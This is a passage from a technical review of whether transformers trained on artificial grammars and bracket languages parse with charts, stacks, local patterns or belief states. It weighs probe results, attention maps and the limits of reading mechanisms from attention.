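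Garnier-Brun and colleagues also show how these networks' four layers can be enough for belief propagation, even though going up the tree and back down would seem to take eight. The vector at each position stores a table that gives the probability of the rest of the block for each possible ancestor of the block and each possible symbol at that position. With four symbols, the table has 16 entries. Each layer reads the neighbouring block and updates the table so that it refers to the ancestor one level higher. After the fourth layer, summing over the possible roots gives the probability of each symbol at that position, so no downward pass is needed. The table entries represent constituents with a hole in them, which Jerad and colleagues also use to parse in few steps.

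This construction needs only 28 numbers per position, and the trained networks have 128. Its attention depends only on position and is compatible with the maps the researchers observed. They offer it as proof that the computation is possible and say it isn't an exact account of what the trained networks do. The maps alone can't establish which computation the networks use, because they fit one that climbs and descends the tree, one that only climbs, and possibly others. The networks also don't need one layer per level, since three-layer networks learned to name the root about as well as four-layer ones.

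### Next-symbol models on a fixed tree

Zhou and colleagues used the same task as Allen-Zhu and Li, predicting each next symbol from the ones before it. Their networks' predictions closely matched the grammar's true next-symbol probabilities. By probing the hidden states, they found information that classical parsing algorithms use. Early layers gather local patterns, and later layers combine them into a compact summary from which the network predicts the next symbol.

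Zhou and colleagues also constructed a transformer by hand that parses binary grammars with a number of layers proportional to the logarithm of the string length. For example, a balanced binary tree over 1,024 symbols has ten levels, so parsing it takes ten rounds. They report that the trained networks' predictions and hidden states closely resemble those of the hand-built transformer.

This extends the cfg3 finding that nonterminals near the root become readable only in later layers, and adds a specific algorithm to compare the networks with. The resemblance is weaker evidence for chart parsing because the tree is fixed. A network that has learned the tree's shape can work out by counting which constituents end at a position, and almost any method that follows the hierarchy would naturally take one round per level.

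### Many tree shapes and a single prediction

In Parley's experiment, the tree is again unknown, but the grammar is simple enough to analyse on paper. It has three rounds of rewriting and eight symbols at each level. Every nonterminal has 2 rules with two parts and 16 rules with three parts, drawn at random, so a quarter of all pairs and a quarter of all triples match some rule. Strings have 8 to 27 symbols, and there are 1,872 possible tree shapes. Parley trained GPT-2-style networks with causal masking only to predict the final symbol, using fresh strings at every step.

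One group of networks was trained on strings of every shape, with two-part and three-part rules equally likely. The other was trained only on strings in which every constituent has three parts. Parley tested both groups on new strings of the second kind. The trees of these strings have 13 branching nodes, so only one in 8,192 strings in the varied training set has this shape. By the last checkpoint Parley examined, after about two million steps, a network in the first group had been trained on some 268 million strings, about 33,000 of them with the test shape. More than 10¹⁶ strings of that shape are possible, so memorisation can't explain success.

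The prediction error falls in steps separated by long flat stretches, and Parley could calculate in advance where the flat stretches should lie. At first the network predicts the last symbol from only the two before it. If the last three symbols form a single constituent, about two candidates for the last symbol fit the rules. But the last two symbols might form a constituent without the third-to-last, which allows about two more candidates. The network doesn't yet distinguish these readings, which raises its error by about (1 − f) ln 2, where f is the fraction of combinations that match a rule, here one quarter. The factor (1 − f) corrects for symbols that fit both readings.

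The next step down removes this confusion. Parley argues that the network does this by recognising that the three symbols before the last three also form a constituent. Two valid triples in a row rarely arise by accident, so the last triple must be genuine as well. Probe results are consistent with this. At that stage, probes can already read the nonterminal over symbols 22 to 24 at position 24, where the constituent ends, but cannot yet read the nonterminal over symbols 19 to 21 at position 21.

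The remaining two steps match the error of an inside-outside algorithm that knows first only the lowest two levels of rules, then all three. By Parley's approximate formula, the average number of candidates for the final symbol falls from about 2 to 1.4 and then to 1.3. A probe can read the nonterminal over the first nine symbols, which sits just below the root, only at the last step. So the network learns each piece of the tree when, according to the calculation, it needs that piece to improve.

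This is the best evidence so far that a hidden nonterminal helps the network's predictions, because its appearance coincides with a predicted drop in error. But it only shows that the two happen together, since Parley didn't erase the nonterminal from a trained network to see whether the error went back up.

Learning in steps may also depend on the grammar. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) reports that small transformers trained on other artificial grammars reduce their error on all subgrammars in parallel, where a subgrammar is roughly a part of the grammar that generates strings of its own. In Parley's grammar, the clues get steadily weaker at higher levels, which favours learning one level at a time. The two results also don't strictly conflict, since errors can fall together and still reach their minimum at different times.

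### An inside pass followed by an outside pass?

Parley then tested where in the network the final prediction forms by training a probe on the last position after every layer to predict the missing symbol. In a three-layer network trained on the single shape, the probe after layer k does as well as is possible with knowledge of k levels of rules. Garnier-Brun and colleagues had found the same layer-by-layer improvement.

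In contrast, in networks with 6 and 12 layers trained on varying shapes, the nonterminal over the first nine symbols becomes readable around the middle layers, and the prediction at the last position keeps improving through the second half. Parley interprets the first half as an inside pass, which builds up constituents, and the second as an outside pass, which uses the whole context to discard wrong constituents and refine the prediction. Causal masking doesn't prevent this particular outside pass, because predicting the last symbol requires outside probabilities only for spans that end at the last position, and these have nothing to their right.

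The test strings and the best achievable error are practically the same for both kinds of training, so not knowing the shape evidently changes how the network organises its work. It is less certain that the two halves are inside and outside passes, because any network that first settles the structure at earlier positions and then carries the result to the last position would give a similar profile. If the network does run inside-outside, the inside pass should also produce false constituents that fit the rules locally (called off-tree items for the chart of abd), and the outside pass should eliminate them, as in Parley's own illustration of the algorithm. Parley's probes tested only for nonterminals of the true tree, so they did not check this prediction.

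Another difficulty is that the test strings, at 27 symbols, can have only one shape, because every constituent must have three parts to reach that length. Parley padded shorter strings with blanks on the left, so a network could in principle recognise a test string by its lack of blanks and skip the search for its shape. The first flat stretch suggests that networks don't do this early in training, since a network that knew the shape would not confuse the two readings of the last three symbols. Parley also found roughly the same layer-by-layer profile on strings of other shapes, so the shortcut is unlikely to explain the two-part organisation. Fully trained networks may still use the shortcut on the test strings, though.

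The depth these networks need gives some independent support. Three-layer networks were enough for the fixed shape but never reached the best possible error on varying shapes, even when Parley widened them to match the six-layer network's number of weights, tried various training settings and trained for about ten million steps. Parley conjectures that four layers is the minimum, found training better and more stable with six, and saw no further gain from twelve. Counting rounds as earlier for cfg3, up to the level below the start symbol and then down to the terminals, gives five for this grammar, which is in the same range. Parley acknowledges that the failure to train doesn't prove that no three-layer solution exists.

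### Masked words and next symbols

The training task affects which algorithm a network should approximate. A network that predicts masked words should approximate inside-outside, and one that predicts next symbols should approximate the computation of prefix probabilities. Parley's task lies in between. The network reads from left to right, but exactly one symbol is always missing, so the ordinary inside-outside algorithm applies. Parley blurs this difference when it describes Allen-Zhu and Li's result as evidence of inside-outside, because their networks had no complete strings to apply an outside pass to.

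The training task also seems to affect how much of the tree a network encodes. In the cfg3 experiments, the masked model DeBERTa encoded the levels near the root less well than the next-symbol models did. The weak results for ten-word spans in Zhao and colleagues' masked models fit this pattern.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues' masked models are a counterexample, since probes could recover ancestors up to the root. The training strings have only 16 symbols, and the root measurably affects the masked symbol. The networks still needed around a thousand passes through the training data to fill in masked symbols well, compared with about ten when trained to name the root directly, because the long-range clues are weak and the masked task doesn't label the root.

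All of these results fit a simple account in which training pushes a network to encode a level of the tree to the extent that knowing it improves the predictions. In Parley's grammar, the top level of rules reduces the number of candidates only from about 1.4 to 1.3, and the network learns it last. In a cfg3 string of several hundred symbols, the largest constituents probably help very little in filling a blank in the middle, but they help a next-symbol model a great deal when one of them closes and another must begin. On this account, masking doesn't prevent a network from parsing deeply, and a masked model should encode the top levels whenever its blanks depend on them. No study has yet trained one architecture on one grammar with both tasks and measured how much knowing each level improves predictions on each task.

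The two kinds of model also differ in where off-tree items could appear. A masked model that reads all of abd can discard the X over (0, 2] as soon as information about the d reaches position 2. A next-symbol model cannot revise the vector at position 2 after the d rules out the X, so if it built the X, the X stays there and a probe could look for it.

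## What else could produce the same attention patterns?

After correcting for distance, Allen-Zhu and Li found that attention heads favour positions where constituents end, that much of this attention comes from other constituent ends, and that the nearest earlier end gets the most weight. A chart parser that stores its results at constituent ends would produce all of these patterns, but so would several mechanisms that keep no chart. Part of what they found could also come from how they measured attention.

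### Wiring fixed by distance

Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's models have attention weights that are the same for every string. The position-only model learns weights that depend only on distance, and the uniform model averages over windows of preset length. On cfg3f, the full probe recovers the nonterminals from the uniform model as accurately as from the relative-attention model at every level from 6 to 2, including level 6 (100% for both), level 5 (98.2% against 97.5%) and level 2 (93.5% for both). The uniform model has 1,024 numbers per position instead of 768, which might help the probe, but the probe does just as well on the position-only model, which doesn't have the extra numbers.

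The models differ more in how well they predict. The table gives the average divergence between each model's next-symbol probabilities and the true ones, where 0 is perfect:

| Grammar | Relative attention | Position-only | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|
| cfg3b | 0.00011 | 0.00009 | 0.00004 |
| cfg3i | 0.00014 | 0.00015 | 0.00021 |
| cfg3h | 0.00023 | 0.00027 | 0.00036 |
| cfg3g | 0.00034 | 0.00058 | 0.00069 |
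| cfg3f | 0.00043 | 0.00093 | 0.00112 |

On the easiest grammar the uniform model is the best of the three, but on the hardest its divergence is 2.6 times that of relative attention. Even then, the error over a string of 250 symbols adds up to less than half a bit, while the string carries about 268 bits.

The uniform model, whose attention is fixed, does much worse when the symbols are ambiguous. Allen-Zhu and Li replaced each terminal of cfg3i with a bag of words from a vocabulary of 90 and let some words belong to several bags. When the words in a bag had unequal probabilities, the relative-attention model generated valid strings 92.9% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the uniform model.

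Position-based attention can't explain the corrected attention patterns, because subtracting the average for each distance removes nearly all of its effect. But a network can store the nonterminals without these patterns, which casts doubt on how much they matter. Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that position-based attention alone isn't enough to learn these grammars. Their results support a weaker claim, that attention which responds to the string makes predictions more accurate, especially on harder grammars.

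Defenders of dynamic programming can reply that fixed attention doesn't rule out a chart, because a network can be selective about what each position writes instead of which positions a head reads. Suppose a feed-forward layer adds a code for a level-4 nonterminal only at positions where a level-4 constituent ends. These constituents are at least eight symbols long, so a window of seven symbols contains at most one such end. A head that averages over the window therefore returns a scaled copy of that code, or zero if the window contains no end. To look further back, a later layer can rescale the averages for windows of 7 and 15 into sums and subtract the first from the second. This leaves the positions 8 to 15 places back, which again contain at most one level-4 end. The uniform model's windows of 1, 3, 7, 15 and 31 symbols are each one symbol shorter than the shortest constituent at levels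 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. So the model could join neighbouring constituents using heads whose attention doesn't depend on the string, although nobody has checked whether it does.

Parley and colleagues built a network that works on this principle. Each layer of their Inside Neural Network has one fixed filter for two-part rules and another for three-part rules, so its internal maps mirror the cells of a chart. They trained a transformer, an ordinary convolutional network and the Inside Neural Network to name the root symbol of a string. As the number of symbols in the grammar grew, the number of training examples each network needed grew at the same rate. On grammars with three levels, the Inside Neural Network needed far fewer examples than the transformer, with the convolutional network in between. *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages* (2025) reports that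 convolutional networks also improved faster with more data than transformers did on next-symbol prediction. Wiring that ignores content therefore suits hierarchical data well, but a network with such wiring may or may not be filling a chart.

### Information that good prediction requires

Nonterminals might appear in the hidden states simply because accurate prediction depends on them. The clearest theory of this concerns hidden Markov models, random processes that move among hidden states and emit a symbol at each move. An observer who sees only the symbols can work out how probable each hidden state is, and this list of probabilities is the belief state. Each new symbol x updates it by Bayes' rule:

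new belief = (old belief × T(x)) / (sum of the entries of old belief × T(x))

For each pair of states, the matrix T(x) gives the probability of moving from one to the other while emitting x. An optimal predictor needs nothing from the past except the belief state, as *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) explains.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on such processes and recovered the belief states from the hidden states by linear regression. The hidden states also kept distinctions that don't affect the next-symbol probabilities. One example in the paper is a process that emits 0, then 1, then a random bit, and repeats. After "01", the next symbol must be the random bit, so 0 and 1 are equally likely. They are also equally likely after "10", because the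 observer can't tell whether the 1 or the 0 was the random bit. The two prefixes still have different belief states, since the symbol after next is certain to be 0 after "01" but not after "10".

To test whether networks preserve such differences, the researchers used a process with 36 belief states, many of which give the same next-symbol probabilities. Distances between the network's representations closely matched distances between the true belief states (R² = 0.95) but poorly matched distances between next-symbol probabilities (R² = 0.31). The researchers could read the belief states only from all the layers together, because the last layer had lost some of the distinctions.

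The theory extends to cfg3, which also has a finite number of hidden states. The possible continuations of a prefix depend only on its open constituents and their finished parts. An open constituent has zero, one or two finished parts, each with one of three names, so there are 1 + 3 + 9 = 13 possibilities. With six levels, there are at most 13⁶, or about 4.8 million, hidden states. An accurate predictor has to keep track of the names of finished constituents whose parents are still open, and a probe could find those names whatever algorithm computed them.

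Some off-tree items are necessary for the same reason, such as the X after ab in the small example grammar. A probe that found the X at position 2 would therefore find something every accurate predictor needs, whether or not it uses a chart.

Other off-tree items are useless for prediction. Suppose the example grammar also had the rules S → E F and E → B C. An E could then occur only at the start of a string. CKY would still enter an E over (1, 3] in abc, because B and C fit the rule, although no continuation could use it. We can call such an item dead, and one like the X after ab live. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) points out that two prefixes with the same belief state cannot affect the future differently, so a predictor loses nothing by ignoring dead items. Finding dead items in a transformer would be good evidence of a bottom-up chart. Earley's parser never builds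 them, though, so their absence wouldn't rule out every chart parser.

The belief-state argument explains the probe results better than it explains attention. It doesn't specify where a network stores information or how it gathers it, and a transformer can recompute things it didn't store because earlier positions stay visible. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes one-layer transformers that learned a process with three hidden states using attention that depended almost only on distance. In one setting, the weight on a symbol fell by a factor of about 0.55 with each step back. The attention layer added up a separate correction for each past symbol, as though the symbols didn't interact, and the feed-forward layer turned the sum into the belief state. A network can therefore reach nearly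 the right beliefs without favoring structurally important positions, at least on a process without nested phrases.

The probes recovered information that prediction alone doesn't require. When a level-4 constituent ends, its last level-5 part ends at the same position, and the name of that part no longer affects what comes next. Rules average 2.5 parts, so this happens at about two out of five level-5 constituent ends. A network that kept only its belief state could drop the names there, and a probe would have to guess them from the parent's name. Yet probes that read only the neighbourhood of a constituent end were almost perfect. This is what one would expect if the network had built the parent from its parts. But any bottom-up method would leave the names behind, and nothing in training rewards a network for erasing them.

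### Constituent ends as summary positions

Language models trained on ordinary text often store information about a phrase at a position near its end, where later positions can read it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023) describes this behaviour at commas and periods, which have no sentiment of their own. The experiment ran a model on short stories about several people's moods and patched some of its internal activations, replacing them with ones from a run on another input. Patching the phrases before the commas reduced the model's performance by 38%, and patching only the values that heads read from the commas reduced it by 37%. The model relied more on the information stored at punctuation when the phrase was further away. Patching the periods had 0.29 times the effect of patching the phrases before them with nothing in between, and 1.15 times the effect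 with 22 tokens in between.

*LLM-Microscope* (2025) found a similar tendency by trying to reconstruct the preceding text from the vector at a single position. In models from the OPT, Phi and Llama families, reconstruction worked best at determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks, and worst at nouns and adjectives.

In cfg3, the end of a constituent is the first position from which the whole constituent is visible, so it is a natural place to store a summary of it. A later position could read the nearest summary at each level to learn which parts of each open constituent have already ended, and use that to predict the next symbol. This would produce attention to the nearest ends at every level, even if the network never combined two summaries into the name of a larger constituent, since other heads could work out that name from the symbols.

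Corrected attention depends more on whether the position being read is a constituent end than on whether the reading position is one, which fits summaries slightly better than chart parsing. In Allen-Zhu and Li's recurrences, long-range reads start from positions where a constituent has just ended, and a position in the middle of a short constituent needs only nearby information. A summary is useful at every later position, which could explain the difference. Allen-Zhu and Li's explanation, that the network often needs one more symbol to recognise an end, is also plausible. Measuring how strongly positions further inside a constituent read distant ends would help to decide between the two.

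The main difficulty for the summary account is that cfg3 has no punctuation. Each of its three terminals can occur inside a constituent or at its end, so the network has to find the ends before it can put summaries there, and finding them is most of the work of parsing. Once it has found the ends, summaries could explain how it reads from them. But the summaries could also be part of a dynamic program, because Allen-Zhu and Li's second recurrence uses finished constituents in the same way to determine what can come next. The two accounts differ on whether the network also builds larger constituents from the summaries.

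### A stack that holds one parse

A shift-reduce parser reads a string from left to right and keeps a stack, a list that changes only at the top. It shifts each new symbol onto the stack. When the top items match the right-hand side of a rule, it can reduce them, replacing them with the rule's nonterminal. It commits to one analysis at a time and records nothing about the alternatives.

In the earlier 12-symbol example, level-6 constituents end at positions 2, 5, 7, 10 and 12, and level-5 constituents end at 5 and 12. At position 5, a stack parser reduces the first two level-6 constituents to a level-5 constituent. It then adds the level-6 constituents that end at 7, 10 and 12 to its stack, and reduces those three to another level-5 constituent. If the network stores each item where its constituent ends, position 12 has to read positions 10 and 7 for this reduction, and then position 5 to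 continue at the next level up. These are the nearest ends at each level, as in the corrected attention averages. The parser would not need to read position 2 again, because the constituent that ended there is already part of a larger one.

The stack is also small. An open cfg3 constituent has at most two finished parts, so at most 12 items are waiting at any time, counting terminals, compared with up to 918 cells ending at a single position in a full chart.

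Researchers have looked for stacks in models trained on ordinary text. *Probing for Incremental Parse States in Autoregressive Language Models* (2022) describes probes that predict the actions of a stack-based parser from a model's hidden states. The parser links words instead of grouping them into constituents. The probes assign probabilities to whole sequences of actions, so they can represent several parses at once. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) applied probes of this type to the small model Pythia-70m. A stack-based probe can show that a model's vectors contain enough information to operate a stack, but a chart would also provide that information. Singh (2026), in *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, and *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence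 Transformers* (2026) intervened on models of counter and bracket languages and found predictions that depend on stack-like information.

Local ambiguity is a problem for a parser that commits to a single analysis. After ab, a parser that reduces A and B to X has to predict c with certainty, although d follows 30% of the time. Waiting for the next symbol before reducing doesn't remove the need to predict that symbol. The parser can still predict well if it leaves A and B on the stack and has learned that c follows this pair with probability 0.7. The unreduced stack then represents both analyses. This works as long as the analyses agree on everything below the top few items, and fails when they differ over a long stretch.

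The divergence figures limit how often a network can commit too early. Suppose it gives c a probability of 0.95 where the true value is 0.7. The divergence at that position is 0.7 ln(0.7/0.95) + 0.3 ln(0.3/0.05), or about 0.32. The relative-attention model's average on cfg3f is 0.00043, which allows at most one such mistake in about 750 symbols, or one in every three strings. So if the model follows a single parse, it rarely commits while a serious alternative remains. That could be because it tracks the alternatives, or because alternatives in cfg3f seldom last long.

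Globally ambiguous strings would be a harder test for a stack, but existing results on them provide little evidence. Models learned the ambiguous families cfg8 and cfg0 well, but Allen-Zhu and Li report only how often the generated strings were valid. A model that follows one parse at a time can always generate valid strings, but its probabilities would be wrong because they would omit the contributions of the other parses.

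### Tables of local patterns

A network might recognise constituents by matching them against a memorised table of short sequences. This would work well at the lowest levels of cfg3f. Each nonterminal there has three or four rules with two or three symbols each, so a level-5 nonterminal can expand into terminals in at most 4 × 4³ = 256 ways. But the number of possible expansions grows very quickly at higher levels. Even if every nonterminal had only three rules and every rule only two symbols, there would be 2,187 ways to expand a level-4 nonterminal, 14 million for level 3 and 6 × 10¹⁴ for level 2. GPT-2 small has 86 million weights and can't store a table for the top levels, yet probes can read the nonterminals there.

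DeBERTa may need only the nearest symbols to fill in a blank, so its probe results suggest what to expect from a network that relies on local patterns. On cfg3f, the probe recovers level 4 slightly more accurately from DeBERTa than from the relative-attention model, at 96.3% against 94.8%. DeBERTa falls behind at level 3, with 84.0% against 92.9%. At level 2 it reaches 77.5%, closer to the untrained network's 68.6% than to the relative-attention model's 93.5%.

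A more compact version applies the patterns in layers. The network would match sequences of symbols to level-6 nonterminals, then sequences of those to level-5 nonterminals, and so on, keeping only the best match at each step. It would have no chart, but it would store nonterminals at constituent ends and attend from one end to the nearest earlier one, which fits all of the attention results. It would differ from a chart parser only in discarding the other matches, which a chart parser would keep.

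Research on how networks learn grammars suggests that they might keep the second match. Parley and colleagues propose a learning algorithm that uses only local statistics. It measures how strongly each pair of neighbouring symbols correlates with the root of the tree, then groups pairs with the same correlations, since those have the same parent. It does the same for triples, after subtracting the part of each triple's correlation that comes from the pairs inside it. It then marks every place where a rule it has found could apply, and repeats the whole procedure one level up. These marks form a chart that includes false constituents, because neighbours that don't belong together can still match a rule. The probability of such a match is roughly the fraction of combinations that are valid.

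So a network could learn from local patterns and still end up with a chart parser, including the items that aren't in the final parse tree. Parley and colleagues add that a method that doesn't rebuild the tree would need a number of examples that grows faster than any polynomial. But their task was to name the root symbol, and their theory describes a proposed algorithm, not the training of an actual network. It also shows that false matches are harmless only when the number of symbols is very large, while cfg3 has three per level.

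In *Unraveling Syntax*, Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio prove that a model's total prediction error is a sum of its errors on the top-level subgrammars, and that each of those errors is in turn a sum of errors on smaller subgrammars. Training can therefore reduce the error on each subgrammar without the network learning one general parsing procedure. This fits their finding that small transformers learn all the subgrammars in parallel.

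Jerad and colleagues read this as a sign that trained transformers parse in parallel, but the experiments concern skills that improve during the same stretch of training. Parallel parsing means that a trained network works on many constituents of one string at the same time. Schulz and colleagues didn't study whether particular heads or layers correspond to subgrammars, and all their grammars were unambiguous, so their results provide little evidence about charts.

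Another of their experiments appears to favour local patterns. They trained a small transformer on nested parentheses and tested it on long inputs whose correct next-symbol probabilities were always the same. The error stayed low when the inputs grew longer at the same depth, but rose when they grew deeper. A network with a table of common patterns would behave like this, because deep nesting is rare in the training data. A bottom-up parser with a fixed number of layers would too, once the nesting exceeded the number of rounds it could complete. The researchers leave open whether the failure is a limit of the network or of its training. The cfg3 grammars can't show the same effect, since all their trees have the same depth.

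These experiments also show how much networks with the same training can differ internally. The researchers trained two-layer transformers from 30 random starting points on a grammar resembling Python and compared their activations with a measure that is 1 when two networks arrange the inputs in the same way. The average similarity was about 0.26 for the attention layers and 0.54 for the feed-forward layers. Networks with different activations could still use the same mechanism, but Allen-Zhu and Li trained each model only once, so they can't say whether another run would have produced the same heads.

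### Artefacts of averaging and subtraction

Subtracting a head's average attention weight at each distance removes the effect of distance completely only if the other effects add to it. In softmax, they multiply. For example, a head that raises the score of every constituent end by a fixed amount multiplies the weights of those ends by a fixed factor relative to other positions.

Suppose a head gives an ordinary symbol a weight of 0.10 at three places back and 0.02 at ten places back, and gives constituent ends 1.5 times as much. If two in five positions are ends, the head's average weights at these distances are 0.12 and 0.024. Subtracting the average leaves an end with a corrected weight of 0.15 − 0.12 = 0.03 at distance three and 0.03 − 0.024 = 0.006 at distance ten. The corrected weight is five times as large for the nearer end, although the head increases the weight of ends by the same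 factor at both distances. Dividing by the average would avoid this, since the ratio is 1.25 in both cases.

A preference for nearby symbols combined with a preference for ends in general would therefore be enough to explain the finding that attention favours the *nearest* end. This is compatible with dynamic programming, because such a head still reads the nearest end more than the others, which is enough for the recurrence. But the finding is then no longer a reason to think that the head locates a particular neighbouring constituent.

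The preference for constituent ends could come partly from the symbols found there. In the grammar that Allen-Zhu and Li print, six of the ten rules for level-6 nonterminals begin with a 3, and only 9 → 3 3 ends with one. A head that gave less weight to 3s would therefore give more weight to constituent ends and less to the position just after an end, where the next constituent begins. Subtracting the average for each distance doesn't remove this effect, but comparing only positions with the same symbol would. Lower weight on 3s can't be the whole explanation, because different layers give more weight to ends at different levels, and a head whose attention depended only on the symbol would treat a 1 at the end of a level-3 constituent like any other 1.

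Softmax also makes attention weights depend on how many symbols are visible. A head that spreads its attention evenly gives each symbol 1/20 of its weight at position 20 and 1/200 at position 200, so its weight at distance ten varies even though it ignores syntax. The correction then leaves positive values for attention from early positions and negative values for attention from late ones. Level-2 constituents can't end before position 32, so attention to them comes from fairly late positions, where this effect would tend to hide it.

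Averaging attention over strings can also hide the differences between the accounts above, which mostly concern positions where several analyses are still possible. If such positions are rare, the averages mainly reflect unambiguous positions, where a chart parser, a stack parser and a layered pattern matcher would all read the same constituent ends.

### Predictions of each account

A network could combine several of these mechanisms, for example by matching patterns at the lowest levels and keeping a stack or a chart above them. Taken separately, they make different predictions, which experiments on trained networks could check:

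| Account | Attention | Off-tree items | Ambiguous strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chart parser | Ends read earlier ends, including ends that only a rejected analysis needs | Live items present; dead items too if the parser works purely bottom-up | Correct probabilities, summed over all parses |
| Fixed wiring | No preference for ends after correction | Possible, if the feed-forward layers build a chart | Less accurate predictions as ambiguity grows |
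| Prediction requirements alone | No particular pattern | Live items in some form; no need for dead ones | Correct probabilities |
| Summary positions | All later positions read ends, including positions in the middle of a constituent | None needed | No definite prediction |
| Stack with one parse | Ends read the nearest items still waiting and skip constituents already absorbed | None after the parser commits | Too much confidence in one parse |
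| Local patterns | Short-range reads; with layered patterns, the same reads as a stack | Only where two patterns match and the network keeps both | Errors where the alternatives differ over long stretches |
| Measurement artefact | The preference shrinks after dividing by the average and comparing identical symbols | No prediction | No prediction |

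## What have bracket languages taught about reading mechanisms from attention?

Allen-Zhu and Li inferred a mechanism from probes and attention patterns without changing anything inside their models. Studies of transformers trained on balanced brackets have tested both kinds of evidence more rigorously. The correct way to parse brackets is simple and well known, so researchers can check how much an attention pattern or a probe reveals about the method a network uses.

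### Brackets need a stack but no chart

A Dyck language contains every string of correctly nested brackets of one or more types. With two types, `[()]` is in the language and `([)]` isn't. A parser pushes each opening bracket onto a stack. Each closing bracket must match the bracket on top, which the parser then removes. The depth is the number of brackets still on the stack. The next bracket can be any opening bracket or the closing bracket that matches the top of the stack.

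A parser for a Dyck language never has to keep two analyses, because each closing bracket has exactly one possible partner. Some grammars for these languages are ambiguous, since a rule like S → S S can group `()()()` in two ways. But both trees pair the same brackets and allow the same continuations, so the parser doesn't need a chart to keep both.

Most experiments cap the nesting depth. Dyck(k, D) is the language with k bracket types and a depth of at most D. The cap makes the number of possible stacks finite, with 31 for Dyck(2, 4) and about 11 trillion for Dyck(20, 10). With a single bracket type, every item on the stack is the same, so a counter can replace the stack.

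In 2021, Shunyu Yao and colleagues described a two-layer transformer that parses bracket languages. Its first layer computes the depth at each position, and its second layer attends from each closing bracket to the most recent unclosed bracket. Javid Ebrahimi and colleagues had already seen such stack-like attention in trained networks, so it was natural to infer the algorithm from the attention pattern.

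### How much freedom attention has

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, challenged that reading. By "myopic" they mean methods that examine one component of a network in isolation, such as one head's attention pattern. Their main theorem concerns a two-layer network whose first layer gives each bracket a vector that depends only on its type and depth. Under minor conditions, the network can predict perfectly at every length only if the second layer's attention scores are balanced:

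score(opening bracket, r) − score(its closing bracket, r) = the same number for every closing bracket r

Here score(x, r) is the score that position r gives to x before softmax. The condition applies to matching pairs of every type and depth, and to positions r after which at least one bracket is still open.

The proof resembles the pumping lemma, a classic result about repeating part of a string without leaving the language. Take a prefix that ends in a closing bracket while another bracket is still open, and insert n copies of a matched pair. The bracket that has to close next stays the same. Let v be the second layer's summed attention output for the original prefix, and u the net contribution of one pair. Layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales a vector to a fixed length, turns the new sum into

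(v + n·u) / ‖v + n·u‖

If u isn't zero, this approaches u / ‖u‖ as n grows. The information in v is then lost in the limit, including the type of the bracket that must close next. So u must be zero, which means the two halves of a matched pair must cancel.

Cancellation constrains the attention pattern very little. Suppose the prefix is `([]` and the last bracket is reading. Let the value vector of `]` be twice as long as that of `[` and point the opposite way. The pair cancels whenever `[` gets twice the weight of `]`. If the start marker's value is zero, these two made-up heads are equally good:

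| | Start marker | `(` | `[` | `]` | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.60 × value of `(` |
| Head B | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.15 × value of `(` |

Head A appears to look up the open bracket, as a stack would, while Head B appears to attend mostly to brackets that no longer matter. After normalisation, both heads output the same vector.

Even uniform attention satisfies the condition. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer network with uniform attention and no positional information can generate bounded Dyck strings of any length if there is a start marker. Without the marker, a prefix and the same prefix written twice would have identical averages. Wen and colleagues also trained networks with the attention scores fixed at zero, and these reached over 99% accuracy.

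Similarly, a separate theorem shows that deleting some weights from a large enough random transformer can turn it into a close copy of any given smaller one. Two networks that behave differently can therefore share any chosen weight matrix, so inspecting that matrix alone can't tell them apart.

The balance theorem assumes a network that normalises the attention output before adding it to the residual stream. In the usual GPT arrangement, a similar condition is still necessary but no longer guarantees success at every length, because the useful part of the attention output shrinks towards zero as strings grow. The finite-length version also requires a very accurate model. With two bracket types, opening brackets half the time and the shortest length the theorem allows for depth 4 (33 symbols), the squared error must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁰. Training doesn't come close to that, so claims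 about real networks rest on experiments.

### Forty training runs

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer networks with one head per layer and 50-dimensional representations on Dyck(2, 4) strings shorter than 28 symbols. Every network was at least 97% accurate at naming the closing bracket at the end of a prefix. The second-layer attention patterns were often not stack-like, and they varied with the random initialization, the learning rate and the position encoding.

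Wen and colleagues measured how much attention varies between training runs by summing the squared differences between two networks' attention weights on the same 16-symbol string. Over 40 random starting points, the average was 2.20 with positional encoding and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for pairs of randomly generated patterns. They concluded that different runs learn very different heads.

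The conclusion is right, but the random baseline is easy to misread because randomly generated rows spread their weight thinly, so two of them are never far apart. Two heads that put all their weight on different positions differ by 2 in every row, or about 30 over the whole string. A difference of 2.20 is therefore modest in absolute terms, and sharply focused heads can differ by far more than the baseline. In further runs on 19-symbol strings, with a baseline of 3.33, the second layers of two-layer networks differed by 7.7 and the third layers of three-layer networks by 24.

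The first layers differed little across those runs, with a variation of 0.05 to 0.07 for Dyck(2, 4). Their attention was nearly uniform, as needed to find depth by counting brackets. The variation was also small, at 0.24, when the researchers replaced the first layer with a fixed code for bracket type and depth. The theorem allows many solutions in that setting, but this doesn't guarantee that training will explore them.

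The balance condition was more informative than the appearance of the attention patterns. On strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length, networks that violated it more were less accurate, and adding a training penalty for imbalance improved accuracy. For prefixes of unfinished strings, the correlation disappeared, though the penalty still helped. Balance depends on attention and value vectors together, so it can't be seen from attention maps alone.

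Attention patterns that look meaningful can also be misleading. Wen and colleagues trained a one-layer network to copy its input, which requires no information from other positions. Its head still attended almost only to closing brackets.

### Later work on whole networks

Stack-like attention appears in some trained networks. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer, one-head networks on Dyck(20, 10) from three random starting points. The first layer attended broadly and the second attended to the last open bracket, much as in the construction by Yao and colleagues.

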